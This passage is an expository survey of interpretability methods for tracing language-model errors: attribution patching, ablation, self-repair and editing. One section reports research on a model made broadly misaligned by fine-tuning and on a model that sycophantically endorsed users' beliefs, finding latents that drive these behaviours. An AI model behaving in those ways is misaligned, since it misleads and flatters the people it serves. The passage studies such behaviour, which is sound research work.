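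That saving is doubtful because the numerator of the reliability score is the correction, so anyone who has calculated a component's score can add it without running more passes. Flagging makes more sense as a way to choose which components to patch exactly. An exact patch takes one forward pass, while correcting a single component takes one forward and two backward passes, so measuring the effect is faster.

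The correction takes less compute than exact patching only if researchers calculate it for many components at once, as Zhang and Wang describe doing for the largest models. But a shared product Hδ also includes interactions between components, because it treats them as all changing together, whereas activation patching changes them one at a time.

### Other backward passes and other models

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three passes of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with fixed rules for distributing the score backward over the components. The backward pass treats attention weights and the scale of each normalisation as constants. On 100 prompts from the names task, attribution patching's estimates for the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of only 0.006 with exact patching, which makes them useless, while the correlation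 for RelP was 0.956.

Holding attention weights constant makes the backward pass ignore any effect a component has by changing where a head attends, as Edin and colleagues point out about an earlier method that also held them constant. If the model's error was to attend to the wrong position, this method may miss the cause.

Attribution patching that is accurate on one model may also be inaccurate on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between the two methods' results was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from chance. Attribution patching predicted that one type of change, which the paper calls directional, would have the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative. So before relying on a ranking from attribution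 patching, researchers should use activation patching on at least some components of the model they are studying.

### Learning from a few exact patches

Exact patches can confirm individual estimates, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) also uses them to correct the estimates for unmeasured components. This works because the errors have a pattern. In a small test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On any one prompt, many of the errors also have the same sign.

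Some researchers patch a sample of components exactly, including ones with small estimates, and add the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. If the errors in a sample of five are +0.01, +0.02, +0.02, +0.03 and +0.60, they add 0.02 to each of the unchecked estimates. Using the median keeps the one large error from distorting this correction. They use the remaining exact patches to check the components with the largest estimates.

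In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues tested the correction with 256 exact patches for each layer of 14,336 neurons. The average error was 17 to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. Both methods found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so the correction improves the estimated sizes of the effects more than it helps identify those neurons. The correction has to use the median error from a representative sample. When they took the median from the largest estimates instead, the average error nearly doubled on two of three tasks.

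Errors also recur across prompts, so researchers can measure a component's typical error on some prompts and use it to correct the component's average effect on others. This reduced the error in the averages by 75 to 79% for prompts about facts, but increased it by 52% for prompts about names in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to having measured components mainly on prompts where the components' estimated effects were large. Like the J-lens, the correction relies on averages over other texts, so it may not fit a single failing run.

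### Attribution to learned features

The same estimate works for the directions in a sparse autoencoder, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call latents. They typically use an autoencoder with two million latents, too many to test each with its own forward pass. They first studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and collected 35 pairs of samples in which it gave a misaligned answer and an acceptable answer to the same prompt. A second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs from it.

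For each latent, at each token of the prompt, they calculate:

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation vector at a middle layer, and ā is its average over a large set of prompts. The vector g is the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability. A latent therefore gets a high attribution if it is more active than usual and makes the answer more probable. Multiplying by the activity matters because the gradient alone would favour latents that could produce the answer but were hardly active.

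Suppose a latent is 2 units more active than average. The gradient along it is −0.3 for the misaligned answer and +0.1 for the acceptable one. The attributions are 0.6 and −0.2, a difference of 0.8. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these differences over the prompt's tokens and over all pairs, then select the 100 latents with the largest averages.

The two answers in a pair follow the same prompt, and later tokens can't affect earlier positions, so the activations in the formula are identical for both and only the gradients differ. Comparing them therefore differs from comparing a failing run with a reference run. It finds the latents in the model's processing of the prompt that favour the misaligned answer over the acceptable one. It can't explain why the model gave the misaligned answer on one occasion and not on the other, because that depended on chance in sampling.

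To check the ranking, they steered with each of the 100 latents, subtracting it from the misaligned model's activations or adding it to those of a separate, well-behaved model. GPT-5 graded the new answers. They repeated the test with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. The attribution list had more latents that could reduce the bad behaviour when subtracted, and more that could produce it when added. Its average effect was also larger in both cases.

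The same latent came first in both cases. Adding it to the well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement with users by 40%, a stronger effect than adding any other latent on either list. The logit lens associates it with words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it is most active on heated political writing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Neither behaviour is obviously about provocation, so a search guided by the researchers' expectations might well have missed the latent.

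They acknowledge that the approximation is poor where the gradient is flat. It may still be good enough for sparse autoencoder features. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small, and the estimated effects correlated with the exact effects at 0.9996 or higher. That test measured effects on a single next word in a small model, whereas Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimate effects on whole answers.

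Adding a latent to a well-behaved model shows only that the latent can produce the behaviour, as with the suspect neurons that Eniser and colleagues activated. Subtracting the latent from the misaligned model tests more directly whether it caused the original answers.

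## Removing a suspected component, and how networks compensate

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution to the failing run and check whether the model still makes the error. This doesn't require a run in which the model gives the right answer. However, researchers have to replace the contribution with something, and their choice of replacement can determine the result.

### What to put in its place

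There are four common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a collection of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses its value on another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its value on a closely matched input, which is activation patching under another name.

Suppose the wrong token leads by 1.0 logits, and a neuron adds 0.5 logits to that lead for each unit of its activation. The activation is 5 in the failing run, 4 on average and 1 on the input used for resampling. If no later component reacts, zero ablation lowers the lead by 2.5 and resampling lowers it by 2.0, so the wrong token loses its lead in both cases. Mean ablation lowers it by only 0.5, and the error remains. Mean ablation tests whether the neuron's unusual activity on this input caused the error, while zero ablation also removes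 what the neuron contributes on every input. A general tendency, such as overusing the digit 1, could therefore survive mean ablation because the neuron's average activation includes it.

A replacement value can also cause damage of its own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, where the new value misleads later components. The value might make them process the input as if it were a different one, or it might conflict with what the rest of the network has computed. To minimise spoofing, they search for the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to the originals across a task. They tested this on the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, on a task of choosing between two names. For the median component, this optimal constant caused 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7%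 as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation, which implies that most of the damage from zero ablation was due to spoofing.

If researchers replace a component's output with a constant fitted on failing inputs, the constant will preserve the wrong answers as well as any constant can. Any errors that still disappear must have depended on how the component's output varied between inputs. But the constant can also preserve a bias towards the wrong token that is the same on every input, so this method is a poor test for general biases.

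Another weakness of averages is that they can be combinations of activations that the neurons never produce. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle but average to its centre.

### When the error survives

If the model makes the same error without the component, it is tempting to conclude that the component wasn't responsible. This doesn't follow. Imagine that components A and B both carry a misleading signal, and that a later component writes the wrong token at full strength if it receives the signal from either:

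| Removed | Wrong token's lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | Wrong |
| A | 2.0 | Wrong |
| B | 2.0 | Wrong |
| A and B | −1.0 | Right |

If components A and B are each sufficient to cause an error, the error is overdetermined, and a search that removes one component at a time would miss both. Mueller gives the example of a bottle hit by two rocks at the same moment, either of which would have broken it. The network gets the right answer only if neither component fails, which is the AND case described under activation patching. Putting either component's activation from a failing run into a run with the right answer would therefore reveal it, so Mueller recommends adding activations as well as removing them.

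In a related case, called preemption, one rock breaks the bottle a moment before another would have. The first rock looks unnecessary because the bottle would have broken without it. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models but not yet simultaneous overdetermination, because contributions to the same output usually add up, which leaves each one measurable. Phi-4 may be an exception, since it seems to write signs redundantly.

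The best-known example of preemption is the circuit that chooses between two names in GPT-2 small. Gong, Lu and colleagues report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) that removing the three heads that copy the right name lowers that name's lead over the other only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. After this removal, the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

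### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. For most layers, removal did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct contribution to the output would do by itself. They had expected at least as much damage, since later layers also depend on the removed layer.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. Before and after each replacement, the paper measured every layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. In one example, after attention layer 18 was removed, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that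 grew new heads when one was cut off.

Late MLP blocks also changed. In the intact model, many of them lowered the top answer's logit, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

A network can appear to compensate for a removed component even when no other component has taken over its work. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to a token's logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 rather than the full 1.0. It looks as if the network has made up for 0.7 of the loss.

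McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for an output if another would have produced it anyway. For an error, the answer depends on whether the goal is to explain it or repair it. The component that produced the wrong token is part of the explanation of the failing run, but a repair also has to deal with the component that would have produced the token in its place.

### Partial and noisy self-repair

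Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether this also happens with single heads and ordinary text. They replaced heads one at a time with their outputs on unrelated text in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, and defined:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributed 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

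Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head. The effect of removing a head in a single failing run could therefore differ a lot from the average effect.

Self-repair comes partly from changes in the final scale *s* described under direct logit attribution. Removing a head whose output aligns with the rest of the final vector shortens that vector and lowers *s*, which enlarges every remaining contribution. For example, if the products behind the wrong token's lead sum to 4.0 and the scale is 2, the lead is 2.0. Removing a head that supplies 1.0 of the sum would reduce the lead to 1.5 if the scale stayed the same, but if the scale falls to 1.8, the lead is 1.67. Rushing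 and Nanda estimate that this effect restores around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, and treat the figure as a rough indication.

This kind of self-repair matters less if the only question is whether the error persists. The change in scale at this last step divides every token's score by the same number, so it can alter the size of one token's lead over another but can't reverse it (leaving aside constants that some models add afterwards).

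Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to neurons that oppose earlier components, like the subtraction in the example above. A few neurons often accounted for much of it. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP block restored at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. But the most important neurons varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten in more than 16% of cases. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

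### A scale for ablations

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that compensation has a single explanation. They think later components already oppose a component before it is removed, and that ablation only makes this opposition visible.

Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In every model, the verdict depended heavily on one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin between the right and wrong verdicts by 53 to 57%.

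They then placed every possible activation of a core neuron on a scale:

dose = 2 × (midpoint − new activation) / (partner's activation − original activation)

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's activations on the two statements. If it is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4, and the usual interventions on the true statement have these doses:

| Intervention | New activation | Dose |
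|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Mean ablation, if the average is 4.5 | 4.5 | +0.25 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| Value from the false statement | 2 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 |

Here, mean ablation leaves a quarter of the signal in place, and zero ablation goes well past the value for the opposite verdict. Resampling from an even mix of true and false statements gives doses near +1 or −1, depending on which statement is drawn. Researchers using these methods don't choose the dose, which varies between pairs of statements.

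At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later neurons and other directions contributed to the right verdict. To do this, they replaced each direction's activation with its value for the partner statement and recorded how far the margin fell. Between doses of −1 and +1, the results roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

If the baseline is 0.5 and the slope is −1.5, the direction contributes −1.0 in the intact model, so it opposes the right verdict. At dose 0 it contributes +0.5, and at −1 it contributes +2.0. In a study with only one ablation, the component would appear to switch suddenly from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. Measurements at several doses show that the change is gradual.

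The core could influence 81 directions, and 68 of them had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52, meaning they contributed more as the core's signal weakened, and positive in 16, meaning they passed the signal on. Lines fitted at +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but other smooth curves might fit as well. The response levelled off beyond −1.

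These results challenge the idea that backup components stay inactive until another component fails. They also suggest that some of the noise in earlier studies came from uncontrolled doses. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because removing a head usually shortens the final vector, while exchanging one natural activation for another doesn't necessarily do so.

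The study by Ahmad and colleagues is narrow in scope. They used only pairs of statements that the model judged correctly, and chose the directions because their weights were linked to words for truth or falsity. They don't rule out components that are inactive until something else is removed, and they leave open whether their account explains self-repair beyond the two tasks they studied.

Their second task was the choice between names in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that the core could influence followed the law, all with negative slopes. A negative slope means that a head contributes more as the core's signal weakens, which could happen because the head opposes the core or because it is a backup that takes over gradually. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the backups together supported the right name even before anything was removed. The GPT-2 results therefore support a gradual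 response better than the claim that these heads opposed the core.

There is separate evidence that components oppose each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had added, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. When the researchers changed how strongly a layer contributed, the next layer adjusted its correction. But they didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backups there.

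### Testing a suspect in a failing run

These experiments were not designed to explain wrong answers. But the mechanisms don't require the answer to be right, so a network could restore a wrong token in the same way. If an error survives one ablation, that is therefore weak evidence that the removed component did not contribute to it.

The obvious next step is to remove several components together, but there are far too many combinations to test them all. Gong and colleagues shorten the search by removing the main suspects first, then testing every other component again:

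growth = effect of removing the component after the suspects are gone − its effect in the intact model

In the table with A and B, removing B has no effect while A is present. Once A is removed, removing B lowers the wrong token's lead by 3.0, so B's growth is 3.0. In GPT-2's name circuit, ranking heads by growth placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The results were weaker elsewhere. Growth agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests across four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

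Measuring the effects of single components can't replace this second search. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that replacing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the right name's lead by 3.68 logits, while replacing only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The remaining heads helped the model while the circuit was working but pushed towards the wrong name once those 26 heads were replaced. Head 2 in layer 11, one of the supposed backups, harmed the right answer before the three name-copying heads were removed and helped it afterwards. Three other supposed backups had about the same effect either way, so heads labelled "backup" can behave quite differently from one another.

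Changing a suspected component's activation in steps gives more information than removing the component once. If a reference run is available, researchers can move the activation from its failing value to its reference value and record the wrong token's lead at each step. They can also check whether zero or the average lies between those values. An error may survive mean ablation because the average is close to the failing activation. The average can also be too far away. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for one of GPT-2's name-copying heads, mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of the prompt pairs.

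If the error disappears, researchers need to check that removing other components wouldn't have had the same effect. They can start by removing the same number of components at random, but a random set may do less damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name-copying heads in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the output. Removing those sets did not reveal the backup heads. To test whether the heads they had found were compensating, they also removed the name-copying heads while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs. This lowered the right name's score by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

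An ablation that removes the wrong token may also just replace it with another error. Suppose the logits are 6 for the wrong token, 4 for the right one and 5 for a third, also wrong. An ablation that lowers the first by 2.5 moves the logit difference between the right token and the original wrong one from −2 to +0.5. This looks like a correction, but the model now writes the third token. Checking an ablation therefore requires reading the new answer in full and running the altered model on unrelated text and on questions the model previously answered correctly.

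## Whether changing the located site corrects the error

To confirm that they have located the source of an error, researchers commonly change the activation or weights of the component that seems responsible, and treat a corrected answer as proof. Zhang and colleagues named their survey of the field after this sequence: locate, steer, improve. But a change inside a network can correct an answer without undoing whatever went wrong, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

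### Editing facts where tracing doesn't find them

The doubt goes back to Hase and colleagues, who took the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J and edited each one at nine different layers. They mainly used ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues had based on causal tracing, which changes the weights of one MLP block. The edits replaced true answers with false ones, for example by making the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. The score is the share of the possible increase in probability that an edit achieves:

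rewrite score = (p(new answer) after the edit − p(new answer) before) / (1 − p(new answer) before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49 / 0.98, or 0.5.

If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

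Those two percentages make tracing look slightly worse than it is, because ROME's scores left little variance for it to explain. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more variance for tracing to explain, but adding tracing results raised the share explained by at most 3.2 percentage points.

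The clearest relation appeared for Fact Forcing, where the goal is to make the model give the right answer even when noise is added to the subject. This has little practical use, but it matches the conditions of causal tracing most closely. With fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing explained a further 3% of the variance. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

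Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates over many others. They find this puzzling because reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it, so the layer where information enters should matter. If their suggestion is right, an edit at layer 6 could correct a wrong fact that came from layer 17.

### Random heads that work as well as located ones

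Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how well an edit works in parts of a model that nobody has reason to suspect. They started from a published method for making Alpaca-7B more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true from false answers, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, the method shifts each selected head's output in the direction that leads from its average activation on false answers to its average activation on true ones.

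They scored the model's answers to questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The method worked much better at the 16 located heads than at 16 randomly chosen heads, where it often had no noticeable effect. The difference from 16 such random sets was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Taken alone, this result would look like a localisation with a good control.

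However, the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the edits, so a head with an inaccurate probe may also get a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits to work as well as possible at whichever heads they had chosen, using 6,560 pairs of true and false answers:

edited attention output = W · (o + (a · o) b)

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, W is the matrix that writes them to the residual stream, and a and b are vectors learned in training. If b is zero everywhere except at the chosen heads, the edit changes only what those heads write to the residual stream.

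Trained edits to the 16 located heads made the model about as truthful as training the output weights of every head. Edits to random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tested 24 single heads drawn at random. For 5 of them, editing that head alone was enough for a similar result, though none of the 5 had an accurate probe.

It is less surprising that a random head can do this given that the edit learns what to write from the training pairs and the head may only provide a way into the residual stream. The restriction also applies only to b. The vector a can still use every head in the layer, so a "single-head" edit may depend on much more than one head.

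The location did make some difference, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short. The located heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probability of given answers rather than what the model writes. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), steering randomly chosen activations in Gemma2-9B gave an average accuracy of 79.08%, against 83.96% for the located ones. But the located heads in Alpaca also clearly outperformed random ones until Wang and Veitch optimised the edits for the random heads.

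### From one wrong determinant to five models

Both studies changed general behaviour or facts that the model knew. Agarwal and colleagues applied the argument to mistakes models made in their own working. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B gave a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because of a single wrong minus sign.

The researchers gave five models 18,145 problems to collect similar cases. Some were four-by-four determinants, and the others were integrals that require integration by parts, which introduces a new minus sign each time it is applied. Automated judges, with a person deciding ambiguous cases, kept a wrong answer only if its first wrong value had the right size and the wrong sign. This left 1,528 errors, to which the researchers added 1,725 correct solutions for comparison. They used 1,000 of these cases to choose the layers and the intervention, then wrote down predictions for each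 model before testing it on the remaining 2,253.

In each test, the model reads its own solution up to the token before the sign, and the researchers change activations only at that token. They check which sign has the higher logit, so "correcting an error" means correcting one sign, not reaching the right determinant. Scoring complete solutions at scale was impractical, partly because strongly steered solutions often ended without a readable answer.

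Agarwal and colleagues used readouts to locate a few late MLP blocks, then compared what those blocks contribute when the model writes a plus and when it writes a minus. The table shows one layer per model on determinants, with values in logits. A positive number means that, on average, the layer supported the sign the model wrote, and a negative number means that it supported the other sign.

| Layer | Wrong plus | Right plus | Wrong minus | Right minus |
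|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, layer 75 | −0.72 | −1.02 | +1.74 | +1.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 | +2.99 | +3.38 | +1.13 | +2.76 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 58 | −0.98 | +2.30 | +2.18 | +4.56 |
| Phi-4, layer 39 | +1.56 | +2.12 | +0.97 | +0.96 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, layer 39 | −0.14 | +0.99 | +0.18 | +0.93 |

Agarwal and colleagues call Qwen's layer 75 a stamp because it always favors minus, and Llama's layer 79 an amplifier because it supports whichever sign is ahead. Gemma's layer 58 acts like a stamp when the model gives a wrong answer and like an amplifier when it gives a right one.

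Qwen's layer 75 supports a wrong minus by 1.74 logits and a right one by 1.72, so nobody could tell from its contribution alone whether the model was making a mistake. The difference seems to come from layer 77, which pushes hardest towards plus when the model goes on to write a plus. Errors occur when nothing opposes the standing preference for minus. The study therefore locates the layers where these models write signs, both right and wrong, but doesn't find a separate fault that is present only in the errors.

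### Subtracting the sign direction

If these layers write the sign, removing what they write should change it. Agarwal and colleagues defined a direction d from the model's stored vectors for the two signs, u(−) − u(+), adjusted for the final normalisation and scaled to length 1. They then changed the output h of a located MLP block:

new output = h − α (h · d) d

At α = 1, this removes exactly what the block writes along the direction. At α = 3, it also adds twice that amount in the opposite direction, so a contribution of 2 towards minus becomes 4 towards plus.

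The main experiment changed two layers per model at once. These are the results at α = 3, as percentages of cases, with determinants before the slash and integrals after it:

| Model | Wrong minus became plus | Right minus became plus | Right plus became minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39 / 54 | 59 / 37 | 10 / 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34 / 76 | 63 / 75 | 79 / 93 |
| Phi-4 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
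| Llama-3.3-70B | 35 / 81 | 95 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28 / 37 | 42 / 0 | 0 / no cases |

On the held-out cases alone, the success rate for wrong minus signs ranged from 4% for Phi-4's determinants to 93% for Llama's integrals. The 93% is 13 out of 14 cases, and it falls to 81% with the exploratory cases, which the table includes. Of the 42 signs that changed in Llama's determinants, Agarwal and colleagues count 33 as corrections and 9 as harmful.

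The middle column shows that the intervention also damages correct answers, so it isn't a usable repair. In Llama, it turned 131 of 138 correct minuses in determinants into errors. It makes the model write fewer minuses, whether or not they are mistakes. To use it safely, one would already have to know that a particular minus was wrong, and then one could simply write a plus. The measured damage also depends on which correct answers are tested. In Gemma's determinants, the intervention turned 4 of 33 correct minuses into errors in the exploratory set and 70 of 93 in the held-out set.

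A push of the same size in a random direction changed only 1 of 923 wrong minuses, so the effect depends on the direction. This is weaker evidence about the location, because moving the final vector along d changes the balance between plus and minus by definition. A large enough push late in the network should therefore flip the sign even if it enters at a layer that had nothing to do with the error.

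Agarwal and colleagues tested other layers and found hardly any effect. In Llama, at α = 2, subtracting the direction at layer 79 alone flipped 32 of 204 signs, and at layer 50 it flipped 2. But the formula can only subtract a multiple of what a layer itself writes along d, so it changes almost nothing at a layer that writes little there. A control comparable to Wang and Veitch's random heads would be to add a push of fixed size at other late layers and see whether it works just as well.

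The ablations are better evidence that the located layers contributed to the errors. Removing the direction from five such layers at once, without overshooting, reduced the wrong sign's lead by 4.25 logits in Llama's determinants and by 2.52 in Qwen's. None of 40 random sets of five layers had as large an effect. The ablation changed the sign in 41 of Llama's 192 errors, compared with an average of 11.5 for the random sets.

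What an intervention can show also depends on its strength. Among 163 of Llama's determinant errors, the two-layer intervention changed 14 signs at α = 1, 32 at α = 2 and 71 at α = 3. Undoing the two layers' contribution (α = 1) was enough in about 9% of cases. Raising that to 44% (α = 3) required a push in the opposite direction, which is evidence that the sign can be changed from those layers, but not that they had determined it.

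If a layer was supporting a plus, multiplying its contribution by −2 should also work against that plus. This fits the difference between stamps and amplifiers, since the intervention changed 29 of 68 wrong pluses in Llama's determinants and none of 104 in Qwen's. It is harder to explain why none of Llama's 72 correct pluses changed. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction specifically represents minus, but that is hard to reconcile with the 29 wrong pluses the intervention changed.

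They also tried activation patching, replacing activations with averages from correct solutions. At Llama's layer 79, this changed 27 of 189 wrong signs, but only 8 when the correct solutions had the same sign as the error. In Qwen, it changed at most 3 of 99. This is further evidence that a right minus and a wrong minus look alike at these layers. The test is incomplete, though, because an average over other problems can't contain the information that this particular term needs a plus.

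### Why Phi-4 resists

Of the five models, Phi-4 showed the most consistently late pattern, with the written sign's lead largest in the last quarter of the network in 97% of determinant errors and all integral errors. Yet the intervention changed only 10 of 281 wrong minus signs. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted near-zero success before the held-out test.

One reason is that Phi-4 strongly favours the signs it writes. In the exploratory determinant errors, the wrong sign had a median lead of 17.8 logits, while the medians for the other models were mostly between 0.5 and 7.5. At α = 3, the intervention left about 58% of the lead, which would reduce 17.8 to roughly 10. The only two exploratory cases that changed had the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75.

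The other reason is redundancy. Fifteen MLP blocks supported the written sign in determinants, and the two that the researchers steered supplied only 19% of this support. Replacing the output of all fifteen with averages lowered the lead by just 1.34 logits. Much stronger steering (α = 12) of layer 37 alone flipped 12 of 57 signs. Even when the researchers tailored the strength to each case, they changed only 5 of 10 signs in determinants and 2 of 6 in integrals.

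Agarwal and colleagues conclude that they located Phi-4's sign-writing correctly but that the location gave them little control over it. Their measure of localisation weakens this conclusion, because a peak in the last quarter only narrows the search to ten of Phi-4's 40 layers. Removing the sign direction from the five specific layers they had identified lowered the lead by 0.19 logits, while removing it from random sets of five layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. The layers they named may also not have been particularly responsible, and a better localisation might have named a larger or different set.

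Their results don't fit their further suggestion that subtraction works well on stamps and poorly on amplifiers, since Llama is the clearest amplifier and has the highest success rate on integrals. The size of the lead better explains Phi-4's result. Phi-4 also isn't hard to steer in general. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), changing one direction at one site altered all 24 held-out decisions in which Phi-4 asked the user instead of acting.

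### What a success or a failure is worth

How much a correction supports a localisation depends on how often the same correction would work if the localisation were wrong:

strength of the evidence = chance of success if the site is responsible / chance of success if it isn't

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence. Edits at random sites give a rough estimate of the ratio's denominator. In Alpaca, 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads (about 21%) were each enough on their own. Even if an edit at a responsible head always worked, the ratio would be only 4.8. For sets of 16 heads, random choices worked so often that the ratio would be close to 1. A success still shows that the site can influence the answer, which is useful to anyone who only wants to change the answer.

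A failed correction is evidence against a location only if the intervention usually works at responsible sites. If it corrects just 4% of errors there, as it may in Phi-4, it will probably fail whether the location is right or wrong. The edit itself may also be at fault. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing pointed to the same region as in ordinary language models, and edits there worked when the new answer was a single token. With longer answers, the edits failed much more often than in ordinary models.

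Park and Jo had optimised each edit for an entirely blank answer, but the model also has to continue from partly filled-in answers. When they included those intermediate states, edits at the same location recovered much of their success, so the location wasn't the problem. Someone who had tried only the original edit on long answers might have rejected a good location.

These are the main alternative explanations and the controls that address them:

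| Result | Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The change corrects the error | It would work at many other sites | Optimise the same kind of change at random sites |
| The change corrects the error | It supplies the answer from outside | Only remove what the component wrote, or restore its value from a reference run |
| The change corrects the error | It pushes every answer the same way | Apply it to correct answers, including those with the same token as the error |
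| The error survives | The change was too weak | Try several strengths and compare them with the wrong token's lead |
| The error survives | Other components do the same work | Change several components together |
| The error survives | The change was badly designed | Show that it works in a similar case where the responsible site is known |

As with ablations, random sites are a fair comparison only if they resemble the located site in depth and general importance. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a search for the components that carry a hint from the prompt into a model's explanation of its answer. The top 24 components recovered the effect 2.42 times as well as random ones, but the result failed a stricter test on separate examples. The paper warns that controls that ignore general importance can by themselves make an effect look localised, and it recommends comparing components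 of the same kind in the same layers.

The last control in the table is the hardest to provide, because researchers rarely know which site is responsible. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing localisation methods with each other only measures whether they agree, and both could be wrong. *LACUNA* fixes which parameters will store a piece of information before training the model on it, so researchers can test methods for finding and removing knowledge against a known location. A planted location may be tidier than the ones that form in ordinary training, so success there doesn't guarantee success on a model's natural errors.

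### Right for one purpose and useless for another

Hase and colleagues argue that finding where a model carries information during a run, as causal tracing does, is different from finding where a change to the model would work best. If so, how well an edit works neither confirms nor refutes the tracing results.

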